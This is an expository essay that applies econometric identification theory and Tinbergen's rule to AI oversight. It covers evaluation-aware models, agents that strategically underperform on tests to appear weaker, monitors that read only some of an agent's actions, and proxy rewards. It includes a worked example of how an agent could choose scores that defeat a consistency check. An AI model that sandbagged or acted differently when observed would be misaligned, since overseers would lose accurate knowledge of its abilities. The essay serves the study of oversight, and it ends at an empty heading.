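# Counting Unknowns Against Levers in the Oversight of AI Systems

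## What it means to identify an agent's hidden properties

An overseer is a person or system that trains, questions, tests or audits an AI agent. The overseer sets a few things, such as questions and rewards, and observes a few others, such as answers and scores. It uses these to try to learn or steer much that stays hidden, including the agent's goals and its conduct outside the test. In *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) built a small example by fine-tuning the language model Llama-3.2-3B to comply when a prompt carries explicit signs of an evaluation. The model behaves differently on prompts with the same meaning but without those signs. An overseer who tests only with explicit signs gets the same scores from this model as from one that always complies, and running more of those tests would not distinguish the two.

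Economists encountered the same difficulty a century ago and called it the identification problem. They developed a simple check for linear models: if there are more unknowns than independent equations, the unknowns cannot all be determined. Most research on AI oversight states its results in terms of observational equivalence (defined below) and does not count unknowns or equations. Counting is a way to interpret those results, though it is exact for linear models and only a guide elsewhere.

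### The terms

An unknown is a hidden property of the agent, or of the people giving feedback, that the overseer needs to know but cannot read directly. A lever is something the overseer sets, such as a question, a reward, a test environment or a punishment. A signal is something the overseer reads, such as a choice, a score, a response time or an activation (a number that a neural network computes internally while producing its output). Here θ denotes the full list of unknowns and x denotes a setting of the levers. For each θ and x, the observation map gives P(y | θ, x), the probability of each possible reading y.

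Two lists of values for the unknowns, θ and θ′, are observationally equivalent if P(y | θ, x) = P(y | θ′, x) for every reading y and every lever setting x the overseer can choose. An unknown is identified if it has the same value in every list equivalent to the true one, so unlimited data would determine its value. These definitions follow Koopmans's *Identification Problems in Economic Model Construction* (1949) and apply to each unknown separately. In one of Koopmans's examples, demand for a good depends on its price and on buyers' income this year and last year. The data determine the ratio of the two income effects but place no restriction on the effect of price.

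An unknown is partially identified, a case between fixed and open, if unlimited data would narrow it to a set of values but not to a single one. Suppose a monitor reads 90% of an agent's actions and finds misconduct in exactly 1% of them. The unread 10% could include no misconduct or be all misconduct, so the agent's overall misconduct rate lies between 0.9% and 10.9%. More months of the same monitoring will not narrow that range. *The Identification Zoo* (Lewbel 2018), a survey of the econometric literature, calls such a range the identified set. Here, the related term "ambiguity" means the set of changes to the unknowns that leave every reading the same.

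### Supply, demand and the weather

The textbook example is a market where an economist sees only prices and quantities sold. Let demand be q = 10 − p and supply q = 2 + p, with random disturbances that shift each curve from year to year and average zero. The curves meet at a price of 4 and a quantity of 6, and the yearly observations scatter around that point.

Koopmans imagined a prankster who knows the true equations and passes off mixtures of them as the real thing. Two thirds of the demand equation plus one third of the supply equation gives q = 22/3 − p/3, a plausible demand curve because it slopes downward. Two fifths of demand plus three fifths of supply gives q = 26/5 + p/5, a plausible supply curve. Both mixtures pass through the point where price is 4 and quantity is 6. With suitably mixed disturbances, they fit every observation exactly as well as the true pair does, so no amount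 of price and quantity data can distinguish the two pairs.

Now suppose that the weather affects supply but not demand. In dry years the average price is 4 and the average quantity is 6; in wet years they are 3 and 7. Demand has not moved, so both points lie on the demand curve, and the only straight line through them is q = 10 − p. Its slope is the change in quantity divided by the change in price, 1/(−1). With many observations, the same idea gives the formula E(YZ)/E(PZ) for the slope, as set out in *Philip G. Wright, directed acyclic graphs, and instrumental variables* (2025). Here Y is quantity, P is price, Z is the weather measured as a deviation from its average, and E is the average over all observations. The prankster's trick no longer works on demand, because mixing in the supply equation would bring the weather into the demand equation, where it does not belong.

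The supply curve stays unknown. The curve q = 2 + p, with 2 extra units at every price in wet years, fits both points. So does q = −2 + 2p with 3 extra units. To identify supply, the economist needs something that shifts demand alone, such as buyers' income, or an extra assumption. Koopmans showed that if the disturbances to demand and supply are independent of each other, the weather is enough to identify both curves.

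Rainfall in this example is a restoring signal, an added reading that removes some or all of the ambiguity. A lever can also remove ambiguity. Koopmans's definition applied whether the outside variable came from nature or from government policy.

The method assumes that rain affects supply and does not affect demand. The data can show whether the first assumption holds. The two points above cannot test the second, because a line can be drawn through any two points. With a second supply shifter, the economist could estimate demand twice and compare the results, and Lewbel describes formal tests based on this idea. Without one, the economist has to justify the assumption from knowledge of how people buy food. Koopmans and Reiersol (1950), in *The Identification of Structural Characteristics*, warned researchers against choosing a model because it makes the quantity of interest identifiable.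 The choice should rest on prior knowledge of the subject and perhaps on simplicity.

The economist Henry Moore seems to have made this mistake in 1914, when he reported that the demand curve for pig iron sloped upward. Philip Wright replied in a 1915 review that rainfall shifts the supply of crops, but that it shifts the demand for pig iron, through general business conditions. Moore had therefore probably drawn a supply curve. Wright added that iron makers who doubled their output in the hope of higher prices would think poorly of Moore's predictions. A curve that describes the past well can still fail as soon as somebody acts on it, and an overseer usually intends to act.

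Wright's review was the first known account of the problem in English, according to Stock and Trebbi (2003) in *Who Invented Instrumental Variable Regression?*; Marcel Lenoir had explained it in French in 1913. In an influential paper, *What Do Statistical "Demand Curves" Show?*, Working (1927) explained why a fitted curve resembles demand or supply depending on which of the two varies more. Stock and Trebbi trace the first known solution to an appendix of Wright's 1928 book on tariffs for animal and vegetable oils. In the 1940s, researchers at the Cowles Commission, an economics institute where Koopmans worked, turned these insights into a general theory.

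### The order and rank conditions

K linear equations that connect J unknowns to the readings can be written as Bθ = y, where B is a K × J matrix of known coefficients. The order condition requires at least as many equations as unknowns (K ≥ J). The rank condition requires J of the equations to be independent, meaning that none of them is a sum of multiples of the others (rank(B) = J). A unique solution requires both conditions, and the rank condition implies the order condition.

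The demand line is q = a − bp. The dry and wet averages give B the rows (1, −4) and (1, −3), with y = (6, 7). These two rows are independent and there are two unknowns, so we can solve for a = 10 and b = 1. The supply line is q = c + sp + dw, where w is 0 in dry years and 1 in wet ones. Its rows are (1, 4, 0) and (1, 3, 1), which give only two equations for three unknowns, so the order condition fails. The solutions are c = 2 − 4t, s = 1 + t and d = 2 + t for any number t, so the data can't distinguish between values of (c, s, d) that differ by a multiple of (−4, 1, 1). Another set of dry years with the same averages would add a third row, but it would be (1, 4, 0) again. The order condition would then hold, but the rank would still be two and the same solutions would remain.

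Koopmans stated the conditions for identifying one equation in a system of G linear equations. The order condition is that the equation leaves out at least G − 1 of the system's variables. The rank condition is that the coefficients of those left-out variables in the other G − 1 equations form a matrix of rank G − 1. In the two-equation case, the demand equation leaves out one variable, the weather, so the matrix is the single number d, the weather's coefficient in the other equation. Demand is identified if d is not zero.

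Koopmans also applied the conditions to a dispute over whether economists could identify an equation for total investment by splitting investment into four categories. Identification came from adding explanations specific to some categories, such as a building cycle peculiar to housing, and not from the split itself. In AI oversight, likewise, ten safety scores that all respond to the same feature of an agent count as only one equation. Outside linear models, counting equations and unknowns can wrongly suggest either that a property is identified or that it isn't.

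### Three different obstacles

Koopmans isolated the identification problem by imagining a researcher who knew the exact probability distribution of the observations, which no finite sample can supply. Anything this researcher still could not determine is not identified, and determining it requires a different signal, a new lever or a further assumption.

Estimation error is the gap between a finite sample and that exact distribution. It typically shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so four times the data halves the error. An auditor who uses 100 prompts to estimate how often a model refuses requests faces estimation error. If those prompts all look like tests and the auditor wants to know about ordinary use, the auditor also faces non-identification. The difference between the two problems can be small in practice. If rain barely moved supply, the two points would almost coincide.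 Demand would still be identified, but the economist would need an enormous sample to estimate its slope.

The third obstacle is computation. The overseer has enough information to determine the answer, but working it out is too hard. Somebody with a complete copy of a language model can in principle find its response to any input. But with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), there are 10^250 possible prompts of 50 tokens, far too many to try. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) notes that sampling cannot cover the input space efficiently, so results depend on how evaluators choose their prompts. Undecidability is the extreme case. A program's text determines whether the program ever stops, yet no algorithm can give the right answer for every program. More computing power or a better method helps with many hard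 problems, but neither can remove undecidability or supply a missing equation.

### Reward functions and policies

A reward function R(s, a) assigns a number to taking action a in situation s. A policy π(a | s) gives the probability of each action in each situation, including situations that never arise in a test. Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy to raise the expected total reward, usually a discounted sum R(s₀, a₀) + γR(s₁, a₁) + γ²R(s₂, a₂) + …, where γ is between 0 and 1 and gives later rewards less weight. An overseer who sees only choices may want to infer the reward function behind them. Doubling every reward leaves the best policy unchanged, so the overseer cannot infer the scale of the rewards from that policy. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) characterises such ambiguities for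 several popular kinds of data, including expert demonstrations and comparisons. Even with infinite data, several reward functions often fit equally well.

### Training on human comparisons

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, is a standard way to train language models on people's judgements. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes three steps. Developers first train a model to follow users' requests. They then collect human preferences between answers and fit a reward model to predict them. Finally, they use reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

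The second step usually uses the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each answer i a score rᵢ and sets the probability that a person prefers answer i to answer j at 1/(1 + e^−(rᵢ − rⱼ)). Equal scores give 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Fitting the scores amounts to logistic regression on their differences (*From Approximation to Emergence*, 2026).

Taking the logarithm of the odds makes the formula linear, because the log-odds equal rᵢ − rⱼ. Three answers then give three comparisons and three unknown scores, with coefficient rows (1, −1, 0), (0, 1, −1) and (1, 0, −1). The order condition holds because there are as many comparisons as unknowns, but the third row is the sum of the first two, so the rank is only two. The same constant can therefore be added to every score without changing the comparisons. Researchers remove this ambiguity by convention. *Alternative Strategies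 for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026), for instance, makes the scores sum to zero. This convention does not change the ranking of the three answers.

Gaps in the comparisons are a bigger problem, because scores are comparable only between items that a chain of comparisons connects. *ResponseRank* (2025) extends this limit to language models. If people compare poems only with other poems, the comparisons don't determine how high the poems score relative to everything else. The formula also assumes that people's choices depend only on score differences. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) drops that assumption and finds that, without further restrictions, comparisons cannot separate what people value from what they notice and what they favour by default, such as a familiar format.

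### Black-box and white-box access

An auditor's access to a model determines which signals the auditor can read. With black-box access, the auditor sends inputs and reads outputs. With white-box access, the auditor also has the model's architecture, full activations and weights (the numbers set by training). Grey-box access lies between the two and may include some activations or the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) adds a separate category, "outside-the-box" access, for training data, source code, logs and similar material. It reports that outside auditors often get only black-box access, at the developer's discretion.

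Each further level of access gives the auditor more to observe, so it can separate agents that previously looked identical without losing any earlier distinction. How much it helps depends on whether outputs alone already identify the property. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, varied access, the number of queries and the size of the auditor's own analysis network. One task was to estimate the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups of people. With enough queries, outputs are enough to determine that gap, and in tests on 1,650 small classifiers data and computing power mattered more than access. Another task was to detect whether a developer had answered a query with the model's response to a different input, and access to internal layers was decisive there. To interpret the activations, however, the researchers had to train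 the analysis network on examples they already knew to be honest or manipulated.

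## When the count of unknowns settles the matter and when it misleads

Counting rests on invariance of domain, a theorem in topology for which L. E. J. Brouwer published a proof in 1912. Suppose the unknowns can take any values in an open region of n dimensions, so that each can vary a little in either direction while the others stay fixed. Suppose also that the overseer gets m numbers, such as long-run average scores, that vary continuously with the unknowns. If m is smaller than n, at least two different lists of unknowns produce the same m numbers. This holds for every open region, however small, so an overseer who already knows each unknown to within 1% still cannot tell some agents apart. The survey *Impossibility Results in AI* (2021) traces the limits on identifying black-box systems to maps of this kind, which lose information because they send several inputs to one output.

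The theorem guarantees that some agents look alike, but a particular agent may still be distinguishable from all the others. A monitor who learns only the sum of two misconduct rates can't tell how a total of 3% is split between them, but a total of zero means that both are zero. The theorem also applies only to continuous maps. A discontinuous map could pack two numbers into one by alternating their digits, turning 0.135 and 0.246 into 0.123456, but test scores don't combine numbers this way.

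In a linear model with n unknowns, the ambiguity has dimension n minus the rank of the equations. The supply curve in the previous section had three unknowns and two independent equations, which left a line of solutions. Some unknowns can still be identified in such cases. If an overseer of a system with three unknowns has two readings, θ₃ and the sum θ₁ + θ₂, she knows θ₃ exactly and doesn't know only how the sum divides between θ₁ and θ₂.

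### One lever at several settings

An overseer with fewer levers than unknowns may still be able to identify the unknowns, because one lever can have many settings and each setting can supply a new equation. The relevant count is therefore the number of readings rather than the number of levers.

Take an agent that tries harder on a test when the reward for a good score is larger. Its score is a(1 − e^(−kx)), where x is the incentive, a is the agent's ability and k is its responsiveness to incentives. The score approaches a as the incentive grows. There is one lever and there are two unknowns. If the agent scores 50.6 at x = 1, many pairs of ability and responsiveness fit, including these:

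| Agent | Score at x = 1 | Score at x = 2 | Score at x = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a = 60, k = 1.85 | 50.6 | 58.5 | 59.8 |
| a = 80, k = 1 | 50.6 | 69.2 | 76.0 |
| a = 100, k = 0.705 | 50.6 | 75.6 | 87.9 |

A second test at x = 2 makes it possible to solve for both ability, a, and k. Suppose the score is 69.2. When we divide it by the first score, 50.6, a cancels and the ratio is (1 − e^(−2k))/(1 − e^(−k)) = 1 + e^(−k). Since 69.2/50.6 = 1.368, e^(−k) = 0.368 and k = 1. Then a = 50.6/0.632 = 80.

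The same curve appears in research on language models. In *Scaling over Scaling*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) model a system's performance after N attempts at each problem as F_max(1 − (1 − p)^N), where p is the chance that one attempt succeeds and F_max is the limit that performance approaches. The number of attempts is the lever. In principle, measuring performance after one attempt and after two is enough to find both unknowns, because the second result divided by the first is 2 − p. But Wang and colleagues describe F_max as hard to determine precisely, and suggest estimating it by running the model with a very large N.

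Their caution makes sense because the calculation depends on the formula being right, and they acknowledge that treating p as constant across problems is a simplification. If p were 0.9 for half the problems and 0.1 for the rest, performance would reach 100% with enough attempts. One attempt would give 50% and two would give 59%. Applying the formula to the ratio of these results, 1.18, would give p = 0.82 and a limit of only 61%.

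The incentive example has the same weakness. The formula ax/(x + h) also rises towards a limit of a and fits 50.6 and 69.2 just as well, but it gives an ability of 109 instead of 80. A third setting can help distinguish the two formulas, since at x = 3 the original gives 76 and the alternative gives about 79. Lewbel calls relying on an assumed formula in this way identification by functional form. In one of his examples, a curved supply relation lets an economist identify both supply and demand from a single outside variable, despite an "apparent shortage" of such variables, though the method fails if that variable takes only two values. He warns that the approach usually needs strong modelling assumptions, and he prefers to combine it with other evidence.

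The choice of settings also matters. At x = 0.1 and x = 0.2, the agent with an ability of 80 scores about 7.6 and 14.5. Those rounded scores imply an ability of 82.5, but a reading of 7.7 instead of 7.6 would lower the estimate to 66. At such low incentives the curve is almost a straight line with slope ak, so the scores provide little information about a and k separately.

Sontag's *For differential equations with r parameters, 2r+1 experiments are enough for identification* gives a general upper limit on the number of settings needed when a system has r fixed unknowns and measurements are exact. A random choice of 2r + 1 experiments will distinguish any two values of the unknowns that some possible experiment could distinguish. The response has to be analytic, which roughly means that a power series describes it around every point, and the result fails for functions that are merely smooth.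 Fewer settings can be enough, as in the incentive example, which needed only two where the theorem's limit is five.

One of Sontag's examples is a system of an enzyme and its messenger RNA, with five unknowns, in which the experimenter chooses only when to measure the RNA. Measuring at eleven randomly chosen times reveals everything that measurements at any times could, but some sets of values for the unknowns produce a constant RNA level of 1 and so can't be told apart. If the experimenter also adds a substance that neutralises the enzyme, at a concentration they choose, every pair of sets becomes distinguishable. So using more settings of an existing lever can be enough, but some cases require a new lever.

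### Few types and rich signals

The dimension argument does not apply when there are only finitely many possible agents. Suppose an agent can have any combination of three weaknesses, which lower its test score by 1, 2 and 4 points. Each of the eight possible agents gets a different score, so the score identifies which weaknesses an agent has. A score 5 points below the maximum means that the agent has the 1-point and 4-point weaknesses but not the 2-point one. If each weakness lowered the score by 1 point, the score would show only how many weaknesses the agent had.

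A single signal at a single setting can also supply more than one equation, because the overseer can use its whole distribution as well as its average. For example, two agents might each average 4 correct answers on ten-question tests. The first has a 40% chance of answering each question correctly. The second tries on half of the tests, with an 80% chance on each question, and answers everything wrong on the rest. The first agent's scores cluster around 4, while the second's split between 0 and about 8. The overseer can therefore learn both how often the second agent tries and how well it does when it tries. This assumes that the agent decides once per test whether to try. If it decided separately for each question, it would have an independent 40% chance on each one, and its scores would have the same distribution as the first agent's.

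Economists use a related effect when the size of random disturbances changes over time. Milunovich (2026), in *Identification through Heteroskedasticity in One Lemma*, starts from a supply and demand model with no outside variable such as the weather. The data provide three numbers: the variance of price, the variance of quantity and the covariance between them. The model has four unknowns: two slopes and the variances of the two disturbances. If the market has a calm period and a volatile one, with the same slopes in both, there are six numbers and six unknowns. If only demand becomes more volatile, for example, the observations stretch out along the supply curve.

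### Equations that repeat one another

Even six equations are not always enough to solve for six unknowns. Milunovich shows that the two periods identify the slopes only if the variances of the two disturbances change in different proportions. If both variances triple, the scatter of observations grows without changing shape, so the volatile period adds no information about the slopes.

A larger model can have more equations than unknowns and still leave some of the unknowns undetermined. Milunovich considers three variables and three disturbances, only one of which changes its variance between periods. The data supply twelve numbers for ten unknowns. However, the difference between the two periods depends on a single disturbance and contains only three independent numbers, so there are only nine independent equations, too few to separate the two disturbances whose variances stayed the same.

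The incentive example would fail in this way if the score were akx. Ten settings would give ten equations for two unknowns, but they would determine only the product ak. An agent with an ability of 80 and a responsiveness of 1 would get the same score at every setting as one with an ability of 40 and a responsiveness of 2.

For nonlinear models, the usual check is the rank of the matrix of derivatives, which describes how each reading responds to a small change in each unknown. At a = 80 and k = 1, the rows for the original curve are (0.63, 29.4) at x = 1 and (0.86, 21.7) at x = 2. They are not proportional, so no other nearby pair of values fits both scores. For the straight line, the rows are (1, 80) and (2, 160). The second is twice the first, and other nearby pairs fit both scores equally well. The check only covers nearby values, however. A reading of θ² = 9 passes it at θ = 3, but θ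 = −3 also fits.

### Agents that react to the setting

All the successes so far depended on something staying fixed while the overseer or the market changed something else. An agent that reacts strategically may change that too. If the agent chooses a different responsiveness at each incentive (k₁ at x = 1, k₂ at x = 2 and so on), each new score adds one equation and one unknown. Ability is a further unknown, so m settings give m equations for m + 1 unknowns, and adding settings never gives the overseer enough equations. The conclusion of the slogan about levers therefore holds for such an agent, although the slogan was wrong for a passive system.

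The scores of 50.6 and 69.2 now fit any ability above 69.2. For instance, an ability of 100 fits with k₁ = 0.705 and k₂ = 0.59. The third setting is no longer a reliable check either. An agent with an ability of 80 that wants to appear weaker can score 50.6, 58.5 and 59.8 at the three incentives. These are exactly the scores in the table for an agent with an ability of 60, and the curve fits perfectly.

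An agent's policy can in principle specify separate behaviour for every situation, so each untested situation adds an unknown. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) proves a version of this for agents with evaluation awareness, which can use cues that they are being tested. The paper does not present this as a universal impossibility result, because constraints on behaviour outside the tests could rule out some of the possible policies.

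Whether new settings help depends on how many unknowns each one adds. In the supply and demand model, each extra period adds two unknown variances but three readings, so the overseer gains one surplus equation per period. With a reactive agent, the overseer needs a similar surplus. It could come from a second signal that the same reaction affects, or from a believable limit on how the agent reacts.

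Even a weak limit can help, such as assuming that the agent never becomes less responsive as the incentive rises, so k₂ ≥ k₁. For scores of 50.6 and 69.2, this requires 1 − 69.2/a ≤ (1 − 50.6/a)², which simplifies to a ≤ 80, so the agent's ability lies between 69.2 and 80. But the agent imitating a weaker one breaks this assumption by becoming less responsive at higher incentives, and the same calculation would wrongly cap its ability at 60.

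### When the ambiguity does not matter

An overseer rarely needs to determine every unknown. Suppose a company applies extra security to any agent whose ability exceeds 65. A score of 69.2 is enough to require it, even if the agent reacts freely and nobody can determine its exact ability. If the threshold is 75, the company can't decide, because the agent's ability could be anywhere from 69.2 to 80. If the threshold is 85, the company can skip the extra security, but only if it trusts the assumption about responsiveness.

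Skalse and colleagues give a general test for reward learning. Let f(R) be the data that a reward function R would generate, and let g(R) be the result the overseer needs, such as the best policy. Ambiguity about R is harmless if f(R₁) = f(R₂) always implies g(R₁) = g(R₂). The same data can therefore be enough for one purpose but not for another. They also prove that anything computed from an ambiguous quantity is at least as ambiguous, so further processing of the same data cannot reduce the ambiguity.

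*Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) points out that exact agreement is hard to verify except for simple kinds of feedback and simple applications, and proposes a robust method based on the idea that a small enough discrepancy may do little harm. *Producing Policy Recommendations* (2026) describes the troublesome case for a yes-or-no policy choice as one where the effects compatible with the data include both positive and negative values. A wide range of effects that are all positive still supports going ahead.

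### Bounds from weak assumptions

Economists call their methods for working with ranges partial identification. *Partial Identification in Econometrics* (Tamer, 2010) traces the approach to Ragnar Frisch, who in 1934 studied the slope of a line when both variables contain measurement error. Fitting the line in one direction makes the slope too shallow, and fitting it in the other makes it too steep, so the true slope lies between the two estimates. If both measures have a variance of 1 and their covariance is 0.8, the slope is between 0.8 and 1.25. If the covariance is 0.2, the range widens to between 0.2 and 5.

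Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, derives the general form of the bound that the previous section applied to the monitor who skipped 10% of an agent's actions. Without assumptions about the unobserved cases, the bound is as wide as their share of the total, so the monitor's range was 10 percentage points wide.

If we assume that the unread actions resemble the read ones, that range shrinks to a single number. Manski thinks such assumptions are rarely credible outside ideal randomised experiments. A monitor has good grounds for the assumption when picking actions to read at random after the agent has acted, but not when skipping whatever is in encrypted files.

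Some useful assumptions lie between these extremes. In one of Manski's examples, data from three clinicians place a patient's chance of survival in the ranges 0.4 to 0.7, 0.2 to 0.6 and 0.5 to 1. If the true chance is the same for all three groups of patients, it must lie in every range, and so between 0.5 and 0.6. The first clinician's range is the narrowest, yet the result would be the same without it. An overseer could combine monitoring data from three deployments of an agent in the same way, but only if the agent misbehaves at the same rate in all of them. Stronger assumptions give sharper conclusions that deserve less trust, a trade-off Manski calls the law of decreasing credibility.

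### Choosing when a range is all there is

Sometimes the range includes values that favour different actions. An overseer can first discard any action that another one equals or beats in every possible case. The choice among the remaining actions depends on the criterion. An overseer who can defend a probability for each case can maximise the expected result. Manski discusses two criteria for people who can't. Under maximin, they pick the action with the best worst case. Under minimax regret, they work out how far each action could fall short of the best available one, then pick the action with the smallest maximum shortfall.

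Maximin and minimax regret can disagree. Say a company must choose between two AI agents for a large batch of tasks. Agent A will complete between 60% and 70% correctly, and agent B between 50% and 95%. Maximin selects A, because its worst result is 60% and B's is 50%. Minimax regret selects B, because it compares how far each choice could fall short of the other. A could fall short by 35 percentage points, if it achieves 60% where B would have achieved 95%. B could fall short by at most 20, if it achieves 50% where A would have achieved 70%.

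If the company can divide the tasks, Manski's formula for minimax regret gives B a share of 35/(35 + 20), or about 64%, which reduces the largest possible shortfall from 20 points to 12.7. Dividing the work makes sense when the company cares about the average result, but not if a single bad task could cause irreversible damage, because the company would be exposed to both agents' failures.

Manski (2022), in *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory*, shows that studying identification gives an upper limit on how well any decision based on a finite sample can perform. This limit is often easier to calculate than the performance itself, so it is worth checking for ambiguity before collecting more data.

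### A procedure in five steps

A small example can illustrate the whole approach. A company wants to merge a thousand code changes written by an AI agent, and a human reviewer has found 12 serious errors in them. For simplicity, we treat the counts as exact averages.

1. List the unknowns. They are the total number of errors, N, and the share that the reviewer catches, c.
2. Write the observation map. The reviewer finds Nc errors, so Nc = 12.
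3. Find the ambiguity. There could be 12 errors and a perfect reviewer, or 60 errors and a reviewer who catches a fifth of them. Any other pair with a product of 12 fits too.
4. Ask whether it changes the decision. The company will fix the known errors and merge the code if no more than 5 others remain. The two cases above leave 0 and 48, so the ambiguity matters.
5. Look for a signal that cuts it. A second reviewer, working separately, finds 10 errors, of which 6 were also on the first reviewer's list. This adds one unknown, the second reviewer's catch rate, and two readings, the 10 and the 6.

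If the two reviewers' catches are independent, the first reviewer's catch rate is 6 out of 10 and there are 12/0.6 = 20 errors in total. Together they have found 16, so 4 remain and the company can merge the code. But an error that is hard for one reviewer to spot is probably hard for the other too. If the odds that the second reviewer catches an error are more than 25% higher when the first has caught it, more than 5 errors remain and the company should not merge.

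## Steering an agent with fewer incentives than things that matter

An overseer who knows everything about an agent, including how it will respond to each incentive, may still be unable to get the behaviour they want. Each incentive can affect several parts of that behaviour, and there may be too few incentives to control each part separately. Governments face the same shortage when they try to manage employment, prices and trade with a few policies. The economist Jan Tinbergen worked out how many policies they need.

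### Tinbergen's rule

Tinbergen (1952), in *Interdependence and Consistency of Economic Policies*, observed that policymaking swaps the knowns and unknowns of forecasting. A government starts with the results it wants and solves for the policies, rather than taking the policies as given and solving for their results.

Let y = Ax + b, where y lists the results, x lists the lever settings, A records how far each lever moves each result, and b gives the results when every lever is at zero. The overseer can reach every combination of target values only if the rank of A equals the number of targets, as Acocella and Di Bartolomeo (2005) explain in *Non-neutrality of economic policy*. So there must be at least as many independent levers as targets, much as identification required enough independent readings to fix every unknown.

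Suppose an overseer has one lever over a coding agent, a reward x for speed. The agent scores x for speed and 10 − x for thoroughness, and the overseer wants scores of 8 and 6. Setting x = 8 leaves thoroughness at 2, and setting x = 4 leaves speed at 4. If the overseer minimises the sum of the squared misses, the best setting is x = 6, which falls 2 points short on both. The overseer can only reach pairs of targets that add up to 10, such as 7 and 3.

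A second reward, z, that raises thoroughness by z and doesn't change speed would solve the problem, with x = 8 and z = 4. A second reward that also traded speed for thoroughness one for one would not help, because the rank of A would still be one. Acocella and Di Bartolomeo add that a shortage of levers need not affect every target. An overseer with four levers and five targets can exactly hit two of the targets if two of the levers control those targets and nothing else.

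All of this treats A as fixed. Robert Lucas objected in 1976 that people anticipate policies and change their behaviour, so the relationships a government relied on may no longer hold. When an overseer uses incentives, the agent's choices determine A, so we need a model of how the agent chooses.

### Rewarding only what can be measured

Suppose an agent divides 10 units of effort between two tasks, and the overseer values the result at √(q₁q₂), where q₁ and q₂ are the amounts of effort on each. The overseer can measure only q₁ and rewards it. The agent chooses (10, 0), which is worth 0, although (5, 5) would be worth 5. A larger reward for q₁ cannot help, because the agent already puts all its effort there. With no reward for q₁, the agent has no reason to prefer one split to another. If it is still willing to do 10 units of work, the overseer can ask for (5, 5).

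Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, proved a general version of this result. A fixed wage is the best linear contract when the unmeasured task is essential, the agent can shift effort freely between tasks, and it will do some work without a bonus. This holds even for a worker who doesn't mind risk, whereas economists usually explain weak incentives by workers' dislike of risky pay. The result may explain why contracts for home remodelling seldom reward finishing on time, while those for commercial construction often do. Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest that commercial buyers can better specify and monitor quality, so they can reward speed without losing quality.

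In less extreme cases, the best reward is weaker but not zero. For an agent that doesn't mind risk, their formula reduces to

α = B₁ − kB₂,

where α is the reward per unit of the measured task, B₁ and B₂ are the values to the overseer of one more unit of each task, and k is how much of the unmeasured task the agent gives up for each extra unit of the measured one. If both values are 1 and k is 0.5, the best reward is 0.5. If the unmeasured task is worth 2 per unit and k is 0.8, α is −0.6 and the overseer should penalise the measured task, even though it is useful. If the tasks help each other, k is negative and the reward should exceed B₁. Teachers who drill basic skills may have less time to encourage curiosity, or may find it easier to do so once pupils can read. The case for paying by test scores depends on which effect is larger.

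Holmstrom and Milgrom also considered levers other than pay. An employer can forbid activities that compete for the worker's attention, or can give one worker the tasks that are easy to measure, with strong incentives, and give another the rest. An overseer could split work between two AI agents in the same way, as long as the tasks are separable.

In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield proposed using the economics of incomplete contracts to study AI systems. The fixed wage is the hardest part to apply to AI, because it works for somebody who would do part of the job anyway, whereas an untrained network would learn nothing from a constant reward. The nearest equivalent is probably to take a model that already follows instructions and train it only lightly on the measured task. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) cites several papers that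 propose limiting optimisation for similar reasons.

### Proxies that leave something out

A proxy is a simplified reward that stands in for what the overseer values. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) modelled an agent that keeps optimising a proxy that omits some attributes of the world. In their model, more of every attribute is better, but limited resources force trade-offs. If the agent settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value, because if one were any higher, the agent could lower it and use the freed resources to raise something the proxy rewards.

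One of their examples is a system that recommends content. Its designers value ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being equally. None of the four can fall below zero, and their squares can add up to at most 100. Suppose they start at 1, 5, 5 and 7, for a total of 18. The proxy counts only revenue and engagement. As the agent optimises the proxy, the system may pass through 5, 5, 5 and 5, which gives the highest possible total, 20. But it ends at about 7.1, 7.1, 0 and 0, for a total of 14.1.

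Their main theorem describes when such losses have no limit. Optimising any fixed proxy will eventually push the true value below any given level, however low, as long as some omitted attribute can fall far enough. The theorem assumes compactness, meaning that for every level of value, the feasible states at least that good form a closed and bounded set. Loosely, a large enough change in any direction must be either infeasible or bad.

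In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth accepts the mathematics but thinks compactness is the wrong condition. This condition excludes every value function with a minimum, although proxies can also fail when there is a limit to how bad things can get. The theorem also doesn't show that a loss will occur in any particular case, because the attributes may be unable to fall far enough. If the content system had started with 3 of each attribute, for a total of 12, the same optimisation would have improved it to 14.1.

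Neth gives a different condition under which optimising the proxy ends in a loss. Some omitted attribute must be above its minimum today, and every possible state with that attribute at its minimum must be worse than today's. The system that started at 18 meets this condition, since no state with zero community well-being is worth more than 17.3. Like the original theorem, this result concerns the long run and does not establish how soon the loss occurs. Neth notes that Gao and colleagues observed similar curves, with true value rising and then falling, in reinforcement learning with a simplified reward model.

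Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose two remedies, for which they also assume diminishing returns of a suitable kind:

- The agent can hold the omitted attributes fixed. Starting from 3 of each, it could raise revenue and engagement to 6.4 while leaving diversity and well-being at 3, for a total of 18.8. But it would have to avoid disturbing a long list of things that nobody has written down.
- The overseer can keep changing the proxy, so that it always covers the attributes that currently add the most value for the resources they use. This works if the agent changes the world slowly, wastes nothing and doesn't interfere with the updates. If it may waste resources, the only safe choice in the worst case is to switch it off at once.

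Using both together, with a proxy that trades the attribute with the highest marginal value against the one with the lowest, leads to the best possible state. Neth objects that the overseer would need to measure every attribute and its marginal value, and people use proxies because they can't do that. A more modest approach is to stop whenever things seem to be getting worse, which requires only a rough sense of direction and an agent that lets itself be switched off. This limits the damage but doesn't guarantee the best state, or even an improvement.

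### One price and two differences

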